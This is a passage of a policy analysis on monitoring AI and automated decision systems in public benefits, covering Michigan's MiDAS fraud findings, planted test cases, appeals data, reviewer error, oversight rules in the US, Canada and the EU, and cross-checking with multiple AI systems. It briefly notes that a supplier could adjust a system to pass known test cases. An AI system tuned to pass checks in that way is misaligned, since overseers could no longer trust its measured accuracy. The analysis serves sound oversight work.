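The 85% figure is the better estimate for the automated findings because it covers all the findings that nobody appealed. If the first batch had been a random sample of these, its rate should have been within about half a percentage point of 85%. Either that batch differed from the rest or the reviewers judged it differently. Even a very large sample can mislead if it was not selected at random.

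Properly investigating a random sample of ten automated findings from November 2013 would have been enough to raise the alarm. If the error rate were 5%, three or more of the ten would be wrong in only about one in 87 such samples. If it were 85%, three or more would almost certainly be wrong, and there would be a 99% chance of at least six. The agency could not have estimated the rate precisely from ten cases, but it did not need a precise rate to justify stopping a system that was wrong more often than right.

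The result would have depended on what the reviewers did with those ten files. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Under this method, someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks and so to have worked while claiming. The US Labor Department later disallowed the method. A reviewer who followed the agency's practice in 2013 would have averaged the wages too and confirmed the finding.

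In another 22.5% of the reversals, the reviewers relied on information that the agency had not had when it made its decision, either because they got it by contacting the claimant or because it had reached the file too late. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a similar problem in MiDAS itself. A fault in importing data meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Someone who decides a case again from the same incomplete file can easily repeat the mistake, so reviewers should contact the claimant and the employer, as investigators in unemployment insurance do. This makes each review take longer, and the Labor Department allows states 90 days for most sampled cases.

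The measured error rate also depends on how an error is defined. The agency said that in most of the reversals across the whole review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Reviewers who checked only whether these people had been overpaid would have counted most of the reversed fraud findings as correct.

### Test cases with known answers

Staff can also invent claims, agree on the right answers in advance, and send the claims through the system along with real ones, so they can check the results immediately. To test for the fault in Michigan, someone could have entered a claimant who earned a full quarter's wages in five weeks and then lost the job. As in Arkansas, a test before launch could have revealed the problem if whoever wrote the case knew that averaging was wrong.

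Planted cases are especially useful for rare situations. The office may wait months for a real claim from a widowed part-time worker with income from abroad, but it can write 20 such claims in a day. Planted cases can also show what share of the system's errors caseworkers miss, which the office cannot learn from the override rate alone. If the office attaches a wrong system answer to 40 invented claims and caseworkers correct only 26, they miss about a third of the errors that reach them.

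However, the share of planted cases that the system gets wrong is not its error rate on real cases, because someone chose the planted cases, probably for their difficulty, and could include only problems they had thought of. If the supplier gets hold of the cases, it can adjust the system to pass them, so the office needs to replace some of them regularly. It also needs to check that the expected answers are still right whenever the rules change, and make sure that no invented claimant receives a payment.

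This kind of test is simple to run on systems that answer questions from the public. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. A single test question on vouchers could have exposed this error. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) audited the chatbots they could find at state benefit agencies and found weaknesses in systems that almost nobody had examined. They argue that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate such systems and that doing so is feasible, since the Internal Revenue Service evaluated its telephone help line as it added machine assistance.

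### What appeals show

Most offices already count appeals, so collecting the figures takes little extra work. But the same appeals can yield two different percentages, and neither is the error rate. Suppose the benefits office refuses 30,000 claims in a month, of which 2,000 (6.7%) are wrong. If 900 people appeal and 360 win, claimants have won 40% of appeals, but only 1.2% of all refusals have been overturned.

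Michigan's appeal figures overstate the error rate in fraud findings but understate the number of errors. A state audit found that judges upheld fraud findings in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That implies an error rate of 92%, but the later review reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, while the review reversed some 44,000 others. Many people may not have known they could appeal, since the auditor found that the agency had not properly notified those it accused in 2014.

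Appeals are slow, too. In Michigan, the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, a year and a half after the automated findings began, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A successful appeal does not always mean the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because people often bring new facts to the hearing.

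An office should therefore use appeals to detect serious problems and to learn what causes them. When judges reject nine findings out of ten, the office should suspend the system without waiting for a random sample. Social Security's appeals staff recorded why courts and reviewers sent cases back, and charted those reasons to find the policies that caused the most errors. Glaze and colleagues caution that the share of cases sent back also depends on who reviews them.

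A random sample can measure how well appeals work. For each type of denial, the U.S. Department of Labor calculates the share that was improper and the share that was improper and still uncorrected when the investigation ended. The difference is the share that appeals, or the agency itself, had already corrected.

### Waiting for later events

Later events are most useful for checking claims that the office paid. If a tax record shows that a claimant had a full-time job throughout, the payment was probably wrong, and a computer can compare the records for every paid claim at little cost. Similar evidence rarely exists for refused claims. A refused claimant who finds work a month later may still have been eligible during that month.

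A bank can partly solve this problem by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally turn down. A benefits office usually cannot pay people it believes to be ineligible, so it has to recheck the refused claims. If it relies only on later events, it will find overpayments but miss wrong refusals, and if it uses those results to adjust the system, the system may become stricter with each adjustment.

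Later records can also lack the detail needed to tell whether a decision was right. The averaged wages in Michigan came from employers' quarterly reports, which the agency used to check weeks it had already paid for. The reports gave a person's total wages for the quarter but not the weeks they had worked. When the agency reviewed the cases, it often had trouble getting weekly figures from employers.

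Some people do not appear in any of these measurements. Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, point out that some eligible people never apply. A sample of claims cannot include them, even if they gave up because a chatbot was confusing.

### When the reviewers are wrong

All this assumes that the people who decide the sample again are right, which they sometimes aren't. Glaze and colleagues cite research going back to 1978 that found Social Security's judges differed widely, apparently for subjective reasons. If two careful people can disagree about the same file, a disagreement between a person and the system does not prove that the system is wrong.

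Michigan's interim figures give some idea of the size of the problem. Reviewers reversed 47.5% of the findings in which staff had played a part, and averaged wages and missing information account for all but 5.5% of those reversals. Only the rest, about 2.6% of all the cases reviewed, could reflect different judgments on the same evidence under the same rule. Reviewers might have disagreed more often if they had not known the original decision. Still, most of the reversals came from the rule and the evidence, which an office can fix before it starts a review.

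The office can correct for the rest. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of claims and reviewers are independently wrong on 4%. If each claim has only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.6%, of cases. If the office counted every disagreement as a system error, it would report an error rate of 8.6%, and almost half of those errors would actually be the reviewers'.

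To find out how often reviewers are wrong, the office can give some of the files to two of them separately. If each is wrong on 4%, they will disagree on 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%. The office can work backwards from that 7.7% to the 4%, and then calculate the system's error rate as (0.086 − 0.04)/(1 − 2 × 0.04), which gives 5%. A simpler method is to have a senior caseworker settle each disagreement between the reviewer and the system, about 34 files in a sample of 400. If the senior caseworker is right every time, the only uncounted errors are those where the system and the reviewer were both wrong, about 0.2% of claims.

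Both methods fail if the errors are not independent. If two reviewers make the same mistake as the system, such as averaging wages over a quarter, they will agree with each other and with the system, and the calculation will show almost no errors. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the office and be told to apply the law rather than the office manual.

Reviewers' mistakes matter less when the office only wants to know whether the system is getting worse. If the system's true error rate rises from 5% to 10% and the reviewers' error rate stays the same, the share of disagreements rises from 8.6% to 13.2%. That is an increase of 4.6 percentage points, close to the true increase of 5.

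Human error also affects the standard a system has to meet. An AI system would be doing badly if 8% of its refusals were wrong, but it might still be better than the state agencies in O'Rourke's figures. The office can only make that comparison if it samples its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, preferably before the system replaces them.

### Letting AI choose the files

Random samples are an inefficient way to find individual mistakes, because at an error rate of 5%, 19 out of 20 files are correct. Young and colleagues, continuing work from 2021, tested whether AI could find the wrong decisions faster. They used about 780,000 randomly audited unemployment claims from 2002 to 2018, of which 9.6% were overpaid and 7.6% underpaid, and trained several kinds of model to predict what the auditors had found.

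Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure, since a program that always answered "no error" would be right on 81% of the claims. The best model found 49% of the overpayments but only 17% of the underpayments. In 100,000 similar claims, it would flag about 1,900 as underpaid, and about 1,300 of those flags would be correct, but it would miss another 6,300 underpayments. When the researchers made the model more sensitive to rare errors, it found half of the underpayments, but only 24% of its underpayment flags, or about one in four, were correct. A reviewer would still find underpayments more often in the flagged files than in files chosen at random, where one in 13 is underpaid.

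Young and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the weaker result for underpayments. Some of these errors may be random, or the public data may leave out important details. Auditors may also look harder for overpayments, which Congress has repeatedly told states to reduce. If so, a model trained on their audits would learn to overlook the same underpaid people the auditors missed.

They recommend that AI help auditors choose files "instead of relying on random sampling", with people still making the decisions. This is good advice for finding errors to correct, and disagreement between two systems can also help reviewers choose files. But an office that gave up its random sample would lose its estimate of the error rate, because flagged files are not typical. It would also lose the data it needs to train the next model and to notice kinds of error that were missing from the current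 model's training data. If the benefits office has time to review 500 files a month, it could pick 400 at random and use the model to choose the other 100, leaving those 100 out of the estimate.

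## Who does the monitoring and what the rules require

Somebody has to draw the sample of 400 files, set the limits on the control charts and decide when to switch a system off. This could be the office that uses the system, its supplier, a central unit that serves the whole government, or an outside auditor.

| Monitor | What it can see | What it wants | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office | Every claim, decision and appeal, but often not the model | To clear claims on time and avoid a scandal | A pause, and new decisions in old cases |
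| The supplier | The model, its updates and other customers' complaints, but rarely the right answers | To keep the contract | A repair for all its customers |
| A central unit | Reports from many offices, but seldom individual cases | Wider use of AI, and compliance with the rules | Reports and, under some rules, an end to a use |
| An outside auditor | Whatever records exist when it asks for them | To find faults | Usually nothing, since it can only recommend |

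### Choosing a monitor

The office is the natural choice for routine monitoring because nobody else has the claims, decisions and appeals in one place. Its weakness is that every error it finds creates more work for it and may end up in the news. Arkansas, for example, kept using its home care algorithm for two years after its own review showed how many people had lost hours of care.

The American rules leave this conflict inside the agency. Under OMB's memo M-25-21 (2025), each agency's chief AI officer must both promote the use of AI and ensure that the agency monitors its riskier systems. The same officer can waive the safeguards. An independent reviewer must check each system's impact assessment, but that reviewer also works for the agency and only needs to have had no part in developing the system.

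The supplier knows first when the model changes, and it may hear of a fault from another customer before the benefits office notices it. But it doesn't see which refusals claimants later overturn on appeal, and it has little reason to publicize a high error rate. So the office should get notices of changes and known faults from the supplier, and measure the errors itself.

A central unit can find faults that are too rare for one office to notice. Suppose 20 offices use the same model for the same task, and a fault in it affects one claim in 2,000. One office's sample of 400 claims has only an 18% chance of including an affected claim. The 20 samples together contain 8,000 claims, which should include about four affected ones and have a 98% chance of including at least one. This only works if the offices send in a description of each error they find, and central units usually get much less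 than that.

Auditors have the least reason to overlook a fault, but they tend to get involved late and cannot force anyone to act. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses of AI in its inventory. In September 2026 its inspector general said the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cannot force the Pentagon to act either. In its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO suggests that Congress consider directing the department to carry out recommendations GAO had already made. Courts can order agencies to act, but only after someone sues.

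Unemployment insurance divides the monitoring work sensibly. The Labor Department sets the sample sizes, and each state has independent investigators. Most AI systems have no equivalent arrangement.

### Licences, missing logs and secrecy

An office that buys AI as a service usually can't inspect the model. Air Force officials told GAO that their industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post summarizing the GAO report.

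When an agency tests a high-impact system before launch without access to the code, model or data, M-25-21 requires it either to query the service and observe the answers or to give the supplier test data and get the results back. Querying is enough to measure an error rate, which requires only claims and answers, but it won't explain the errors. Handing over test data is riskier because the supplier then has the questions. OMB encourages agencies to check that suppliers aren't using test data to train their systems.

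Canada requires more. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The government also retains the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. An investigator could therefore rerun claims from March on the version used in March. But the right to test exists for specific audits, investigations and court cases, so it may not cover a weekly check. It is also unclear how a supplier would deliver a large model that runs only on the supplier's own computers.

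American agencies have to secure such rights through their contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI around the start of October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that some who had commented on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. Agencies are also slow to learn from each other's contracts. Officials at four agencies, including the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on testing or data rights had worked.

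A monitor also needs logs, and agencies don't have to keep all of them. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that National Archives guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules. Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarize a 60-page medical file and then refuses the claim because of the summary. If the office treats the request as personal convenience and keeps no copy, nobody can later check whether the summary left out the diagnosis. The office can avoid this by keeping every exchange about a named claimant.

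Secrecy limits monitoring further. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its safeguards for high-impact uses. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment. Secret systems also lack outside critics like the lawyers and journalists who did much to expose the faults in Arkansas. Those critics could do so because the people affected knew they had lost care.

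### The American deadline of April 2026

M-25-21 applies its main safeguards to high-impact AI and presumes that a system is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding claims for important federal benefits. An agency must test a high-impact system before launch, assess its impact, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and monitor the system in use.

The memo requires monitoring to include testing and periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system (such as new versions), and changes in its data or context of use (drift). The memo sets no sample size, schedule or maximum error rate, so an agency that reviewed 20 files a year could say it was complying.

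Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the memo with the Biden administration's 2024 version and describes a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. This slightly overstates the change, since the 2025 text still requires "ongoing monitoring" in its own section. But she is right that the newer memo gives agencies less detail about what monitoring should involve, and that agencies with few technical staff will find it hard to work out the rest themselves.

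Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo, to document these safeguards. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a safeguard in writing, on the grounds that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

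Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one in use, for a document search tool at the Energy Department. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the tool does not seem to have needed one.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The Justice Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several others had posted no update.

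Other agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since neither kind of tool obviously makes decisions about people. It is more doubtful whether hiring tools can be excluded. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). These statements can both be true if a person makes the real choice, but a tool that ranks 500 applicants strongly influences which ones that person reads about.

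M-25-21's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so the memo would not cover an algorithm like the one in Arkansas, even if a federal agency ran it.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's directive does cover rule-based systems, because it applies to any technology that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. Departments rate each system from I to IV by likely impact, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. At every level, departments must set up a way to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" and publish information on how well the system works. As in the United States, the department chooses the schedule.

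The Canadian directive has been weaker on enforcement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how its system meets the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. It also proposed clarifying the role of Canada's chief information officer in checking compliance. Approval would make one person answerable, but a summary sent before launch can't include results from monitoring the system in use.

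The European Union's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between the supplier and the office that uses the system. Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the office must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If the office has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. The Act also lets national authorities order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system, which GAO cannot do.

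This division works well for faults in the model but less well for changes in the office's own work. If the legislature changes the rule on savings, the supplier's instructions may not mention it, and the office itself has to notice that the old tests no longer apply.

The Act requires offices to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for benefits decisions. Michigan's last automated fraud findings date from August 2015, so under a six-month rule the agency could have deleted all the logs by the end of February 2016, but it didn't finish reviewing the findings until 2017.

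None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law. A benefits office in the EU therefore has another year before the Act requires it to monitor, although data protection law already applies to its decisions.

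### No duty to run a second system

None of the three texts requires an office to give the same case to two AI systems.

M-25-21 comes closest to discouraging agencies from running several systems on the same task, because it tells them to protect taxpayers from "duplicative spending". The passage is about sharing resources within and between agencies and doesn't forbid using a second system as a check, but a budget official could easily cite it to oppose one. The memo also encourages competition between suppliers and contract terms that prevent lock-in. These may lead agencies to use a wider range of suppliers, but not to run several systems in parallel.

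Canada's directive has a backup requirement, but it covers outages rather than wrong decisions. An earlier version required "contingency plans and backup systems", in the words of the law firm Osler, in case the automated system became unavailable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* later proposed bringing this into line with the terms of the government's security policy. The 2023 version requires recovery strategies and continuity plans at the higher impact levels. A department could satisfy either version with a backup that stays idle while the main system wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a month.

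Article 15 of the EU Act says that suppliers may use redundancy, such as backup plans, to make a system robust. The Act firmly requires a double check only when a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature. In that case, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions, for instance in policing and border control. All three texts allow an office to compare two AI systems, but the office will have to justify the expense itself.

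### Ten uses at the Pentagon

The rules are looser at the Pentagon. For an October 2026 report, GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

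GAO warned that the ten cases do not represent the department, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025. The seven positive answers may overstate how much monitoring happens, since a plan to monitor is easy to report. But the three who didn't know are informative, because if the people responsible for a system can't say whether anyone will check its outputs, nobody may be there to respond to an alarm.

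The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office sets policy on responsible AI, and the services carry it out, but the office was too short-staffed to help. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that it had filled three of ten authorized positions as of February 2026. The department had counted 378 AI uses by then, and officials thought the real total was higher. They told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

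The council where the services were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that collaboration could have eased. Bot Mutiny adds that the council still has no charter, so it could stop meeting again. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with staffing.

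### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), unlike the Pentagon, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. The January 2026 inventory listed more than 200, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop (2026). GAO reviewed the inventory in February and found that it contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). An inventory can contain all the required information and still reveal very little about whether a system works.

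One entry is for Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Customs and Border Protection operates the systems that do the matching, and ICE states in the inventory that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate.

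Under this arrangement, ICE's officers are likely to find out when a match was wrong, for example because the person produces a passport, while Customs and Border Protection can examine the model. Unless ICE sends its cases to Customs and Border Protection, neither agency can calculate how often the app is wrong.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards of transparency. This is harsher than GAO's finding, but the two partly answer different questions. GAO checked whether the information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford ask whether the public can use it to judge the risks. There is also evidence that earlier lists were incomplete, since the department's inspector general found 66 uses on an internal inventory that officials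 had left out of the public one without a formal justification.

DHS updated the inventory in June. FedScoop quotes a complaint that the department was inconsistent about giving written reasons when it removed the high-impact label from a system. Only one system gained the label, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. A better form would ask for the date of the last accuracy check, the number of cases checked and the number of errors, so that an agency with no monitoring results would have to leave those boxes empty.

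### The dispute over human review

All of these rules assume that people will be available to review the AI's work. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable", was talking about money and staff. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, in remarks Will reported in October 2026. He would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework, protected its networks well and monitored them continuously.

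Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, because in both cases the person who does it is still responsible for the consequences.

Both men work in information technology and were largely concerned with security. Rojas's safeguards suit that concern, because network monitoring can reveal that an agent has opened a database it shouldn't. They don't work as well for benefit decisions, because an agent that wrongly refuses a claim may use only the files it is allowed to use, and network monitoring would then show nothing unusual.

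Phogat's position also has a weakness, because human reviewers don't catch every error. If caseworkers check all 100,000 claims and miss 35% of the system's errors, as in the earlier example with planted cases, 1,750 of the 5,000 wrong answers would still get through. If staff cuts double each caseworker's files, the share they miss will probably rise, but the office can still say that a person approved every decision.

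The rules allow some options between the two positions. M-25-21 calls for human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, a timely human review for people who appeal. It does not clearly require a person to approve each answer, which Canada requires at its two higher levels. An American office that can't check everything could have caseworkers read only the 30,000 refusals each month, which include the 2,000 errors that leave eligible people without money. The other 3,000 errors are wrong payments, which the office could look for later in wage records.

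## How several systems on one task reveal errors

A second AI system can reduce the number of files caseworkers have to read. In the example above, the 30,000 refusals each month include 2,000 wrong ones. Suppose a second system also decides those 30,000 claims, without seeing the first one's answers, and is wrong on a random 5% of them. It will disagree with 1,900 of the wrong refusals and 1,400 of the right ones. Caseworkers who read only those 3,300 files, about a ninth of the total, will see 95% of the wrong refusals.

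The office could also send every claim through both systems, add a third, let the systems vote, or have one check another's work. The figures below assume that each system is wrong on 5% of claims and that the errors are independent. These figures are best cases because different AI systems often make the same mistakes, for reasons given in the next section.

### Two systems and a caseworker

When the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", two systems disagree if exactly one of them is wrong. The chance of that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so caseworkers would have to decide 9,500 claims a month. Both systems are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of claims, so 250 errors a month would go unnoticed.

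The first system's other 4,750 errors are all among the 9,500 disagreements. A caseworker who reviews the disagreements therefore finds one of its errors in half of the files, compared with one in 20 in a random sample.

The caseworkers should decide these claims from scratch, without knowing which system gave which answer. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a similar design to check a dataset's labels. Two language models judged whether texts contained invented information. Two people then reviewed up to 100 cases in which the models and the existing label did not all agree, without seeing each other's decisions. If the two people could not agree, the final label was the majority of their two labels, the two models' labels and the original. But when a label can only be yes or no, two people who disagree cancel each other out, so the majority of the other three labels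 decides the result. A third person would be a better tie-breaker.

People also need to read some of the claims on which the systems agree, because errors that all the systems share appear only among those claims. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations made up of people and AI agents, includes a rule under which a person decides every disagreement and a random 25% of the unanimous cases. In the benefits office, the 25% sample would add about 22,600 files a month, and reviewers would find only about 60 of the 250 shared errors.

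A much smaller sample is enough to test whether the errors are independent. If they are, 400 claims on which the systems agree should contain about one shared error, and fewer than one such sample in 100 would contain five or more. An office that finds five or more should stop relying on the 0.25% figure.

### Three systems and a vote

With three systems, the office can accept whatever answer at least two of them give. The majority answer is wrong when two or all three systems are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%, of claims. That leaves 725 errors a month, and caseworkers don't have to read any claims.

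The third system needs to process a claim only when the first two disagree. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes this method, called CLEV, for language models that give judgments. Two matching answers are already a majority of three, so the verdicts are the same as in a full vote. The benefits office would need 209,500 runs a month instead of 300,000.

Alternatively, a caseworker could decide every claim on which the three systems disagree, which is 14.25% of claims. The systems are unanimously wrong on only 0.05³, or about 0.01%, of all claims. Caseworkers also make mistakes, so the last column of this table assumes that they get 4% of the files they read wrong, as in the earlier example.

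| Arrangement | Claims a person reads each month | Wrong answers no one reviews | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Two systems, with a person deciding disagreements | 9,500 | 250 | 630 |
| Three systems, majority vote | 0 | 725 | 725 |
| Three systems, with a person deciding unless all agree | 14,250 | about 13 | about 580 |

Moving from two systems to three almost eliminates the errors that no one reviews, but it removes only about 50 wrong decisions in total, because caseworkers have 4,750 more files to decide and so make more mistakes. Disputed claims are also likely to be harder than average. If caseworkers were wrong on 5% of them, two systems and a person would do no better than a vote among three systems. Unlike a third system, though, a person can phone the claimant or the employer when the file is incomplete, as many were in Michigan.

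### One system that checks another

The office can have a second system check the first system's answer instead of deciding the claim itself. This is easy to add and suits long documents, since checking one ten-page letter for errors is simpler than comparing two. The second system can also look for specific faults, such as a rule that doesn't exist.

However, a system that sees another's answer may adopt it. *Recursive Organization Improvement* models this as the probability that a reviewer copies the decision it receives. Suppose the checker copies the first answer 30% of the time and otherwise judges for itself, with the usual 5% error rate. Shared errors rise from 250 a month to 1,675. The disagreement rate falls from 9.5% to about 6.7%, so a manager might think the systems had improved.

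*Recursive Organization Improvement* describes another arrangement, in which each reviewer sees only the previous decision and the last reviewer's answer is final. If every system is wrong on 5% of the claims it judges for itself, the final answer is also wrong on 5% of claims, however many reviewers there are. Adding reviewers helps only if disagreements go to a person or a vote, or if the later systems are better at the task than the earlier ones.

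### Samples and silent runs

Running a second system on every claim may cost too much, but the office could run it on 5,000 randomly chosen claims a month. If the systems' errors were independent, they would disagree on about 475 of those claims. If the first system's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, they would disagree on about 700, far more than chance could explain. The office could plot the monthly number of disagreements on a control chart, and staff would not have to read any files until the number crossed a limit. The chart would not show which system had changed, and the second system would not check the other 95,000 claims.

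A silent run tests a new version before it replaces the old one. Both versions receive the same claims, but only the old one's answers count. If the old version is wrong on 5% of claims and the new one on 3%, they disagree on 7.7%. Caseworkers then review a random 400 of those disagreements and should find the new version right in about 63%. The office can then calculate that the new version's error rate is about two percentage points lower, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. If it instead checked a separate random sample of 400 claims for each version, the margin would be 2.7 points, too wide to show that the new version was better.

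Arkansas could have run its home care algorithm alongside the nurses' decisions in 2015 without acting on the results. The state would probably have learned that nearly half of the participants stood to lose hours of care before any of those hours were cut.

Silent runs are harder with agents because an agent's actions change the records it reads next. The office would need to give the new version a copy of the database, with payments and outgoing mail switched off.

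### Turning written answers into fields

A program can directly compare decisions such as "pay" and "refuse", but two letters can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing, so the office has to reduce written answers to fields before comparing them. For a benefits letter, the fields might be the decision, the weekly amount, the start date, the rule applied, and the earnings figure used. Each field needs a fixed format or a list of permitted values. Each system can fill in the fields when it writes its letter. A program then compares the fields one by one, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as a few cents in the amount.

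Comparing the systems' reasons can reveal errors that comparing only their decisions would miss. Two systems might both refuse a claim, one because the claimant earns too much and the other because the claimant resigned. The decisions match, but at least one reason may be wrong, and the claimant needs the correct one to appeal.

Two errors are also less likely to match in fields with many possible values. If both systems get the weekly amount wrong, and each gives one of ten equally likely wrong amounts at random, they will give the same one a tenth of the time, so the 250 hidden errors would fall to 25.

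But comparing more fields produces more disagreements. If two systems disagree on each of five fields in 5% of claims, and the disagreements are independent, they will disagree on at least one field in about 23% of claims. The office may want to send a claim to a caseworker only if the disagreement would change the payment or the grounds for an appeal.

With three systems, a vote on whole answers and a vote on each field can give different results. If each answer has three fields and each system gets a different one wrong, no two whole answers match, but a vote on each field gives the correct answer. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) compared these methods with a third, in which another language model rereads the source text and settles the differences. In 33% of its answers on the harder of two tasks, a medium-sized model in this role included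 something that none of the earlier models had proposed. Such a model could correct an error that all the others share, or add a new one.

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, show how much the choice of fields matters. They gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a proposed federal rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model recorded whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was. In one test, the models described the argument in a word or two of their own, and in another they chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers drew up.

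| Result for the four models | Own labels | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed on the main argument and on support or opposition | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different main arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different main arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Fixed categories raised agreement among the models but did not make their answers reliable. The researchers classified 150 comments themselves to check the models' answers. The models were right about support or opposition at least 91% of the time in both tests, but with the fixed categories they chose the right main argument in only 41% to 70% of comments. Even with the fixed categories, staff would have to read 883 of the 1,260 comments if an agency sent them every comment on which the models did not fully agree. They would read 110 if it sent only those on which the models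 disagreed about support or opposition.

Najera and colleagues don't regard all these differences as errors. One convenience store worker complained about both the burden on small shops and food that would spoil, so either could be the main argument. Najera and colleagues argue that a list of categories suppresses such disagreement without resolving it, and that an agency should keep each model's reading for a person to consider. This makes sense for public comments, where a vote among the models could remove a minority argument from the summary that officials read. For a benefit claim, however, the office has to reach one decision, and the law usually determines which is right.

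### Which mistakes a rule prevents

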